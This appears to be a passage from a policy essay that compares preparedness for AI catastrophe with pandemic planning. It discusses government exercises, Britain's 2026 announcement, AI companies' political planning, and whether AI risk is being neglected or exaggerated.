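The focus on cyberattacks could turn out to resemble the focus on influenza in pandemic planning. Many people in the industry expect the first major AI incident to be a cyberattack, just as most experts expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Some of the preparation would also help in other emergencies, but practice at restoring a power grid does not give officials practice at deciding whether to shut down an AI system that its developer says is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to that decision, in which players took the roles of American agencies and had to interpret ambiguous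 intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. But a think tank ran the simulation, so agencies have no obligation to act on what the players learned.

Researchers had been asking governments to plan for such an incident for some time. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on pandemic preparedness to propose how the United States should prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called for emergency response plans in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. In October 2026, Britain announced that it had started work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

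That announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), deserves a careful reading given how officials once described unfinished work on Cygnus. The government "will explore" stronger legal protection against loss of control and "will look at" how to identify and report near misses. Both would be useful, but neither exists yet. The work officials have already done is more impressive. In two pilots, they used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems.

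AI companies are also rehearsing for a catastrophe, but their planning is mainly about the politics that would follow. Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through what would happen after a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The companies expect a public revolt, and they want to educate members of Congress and shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

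This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that a shock helps whoever already has a plan. The public may even benefit if the companies' plans are sensible. But the companies have an interest in laws that let them keep operating, and a legislature with little expertise of its own would struggle to tell whether a proposal served that interest or safety.

### Differences that could break the comparison

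Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, writes in *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance* that most organisations are in their "pre-pandemic decade" with AI. Neely acknowledges that an AI incident is not a pathogen, but thinks the psychology of funding carries over because preparation produces no visible results. Four differences between the hazards could weaken or strengthen that psychology.

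Unlike pandemics, AI catastrophe has no historical record from which to estimate its frequency. A finance minister can dismiss a danger that nobody can reliably quantify, which suggests that AI catastrophe will be neglected more than pandemics were until something happens. After a serious incident, governments could overreact because they would have no record to show that it was unusual. But the lack of a record may matter less than this suggests. British officials had an estimate of the likelihood of an influenza pandemic, and it made each delay look reasonable. People who expect a major AI incident within a year have a stronger reason to hurry than those officials did, even if their forecast is poor.

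**Who gains.** Nobody makes money by spreading influenza, but AI companies earn money from more capable models, and governments want the economic and military advantages. Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of helping China. In the European exercises, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Curi reports that the economy now depends so heavily on building AI infrastructure that slowing it down could do real damage. All of this strongly suggests that AI risk will be neglected more than pandemic risk was. It also means that preventing an AI catastrophe could require giving up far more than the money in a safety budget. Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so the model leaves out the benefits lost to a delay, which could include life-saving medical advances.

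However, preventing an AI catastrophe is more feasible than preventing a pandemic if only a few companies can build the dangerous systems. A government can inspect those companies, fine them or order them to stop, whereas a virus has no owner to regulate. Models that anyone can download weaken this advantage, as the players discovered in the second round.

Before 2020, specialists agreed that another pandemic would come and disagreed mainly about its timing and severity. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all. This disagreement probably leads to more neglect, since politicians who prefer to do nothing can find experts who agree with them. It also makes neglect harder to prove, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and thinks money would do little to reduce it can consider the same small budgets adequate. But expert agreement doesn't ensure preparation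 either, since governments accepted what experts told them about pandemics and still didn't buy the masks they would need.

South Korea rewrote its law on infectious diseases after MERS had killed people, and the Pandemic Agreement followed COVID-19, but the state laws on AI and the US–China channel came before any AI catastrophe. This is the best evidence that AI will be less neglected than pandemics were. It would be stronger if the laws demanded more, since most of what they require is paperwork, and pandemic planning also produced plenty of documents.

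None of these early measures looks like an overreaction, and the proposals that might be one have not passed. Curi mentions Democratic proposals to ban superintelligence or pause advanced development, and a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch", although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Whether a ban would be excessive depends on the size of the risk. A kill switch that didn't work would be a poor precaution at any level of risk, but a frightened legislature might pass the bill because it sounds decisive.

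### How the three views fare

So far, the view that societies exaggerate catastrophes fits the AI record worst, because the precautions are cheap. Publishing a safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and no government has responded to AI with anything like the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Still, without a reliable probability, nobody can rule out that the fear is excessive.

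The view that AI catastrophe is being neglected is better supported. Safety budgets are small, the federal government relies on voluntary guidance, and officials have not rehearsed a loss of control over AI. But several governments have acted without waiting for a disaster, which counts against this view. A defender can answer that these governments have done only the easy things, as Britain did before COVID-19 when it wrote an influenza strategy and held exercises.

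Of the three ways dread and neglect might coexist, division fits best. It predicts that the public stays afraid in quiet years while budgets stay low, and polls show steadier worry about AI than any survey showed about pandemics between outbreaks. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the companies do not expect Congress to pass anything. The fit is imperfect because much of the worry is about jobs, and state legislatures have responded to at least some of it. Curi also describes the companies preparing to be blamed for a catastrophe, although the prospect of taking much of the blame might have been expected to make them prepare most thoroughly for the catastrophe itself.

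There is less sign of displacement in preparations for AI catastrophe. Cyberattacks dominate the exercises, but many insiders expect them, and repairing weak computer systems protects against human hackers as well as AI. Such repairs are more like masks, which help against many respiratory diseases, than smallpox vaccine, which has a much narrower use.

It is too early to tell whether attention to AI catastrophe will alternate between panic and neglect, because there has not yet been a shock to start the cycle. If the major incident that insiders expect does come, the money still budgeted for testing models and training officials three or four years later will be a better measure than what Congress votes in the following weeks.
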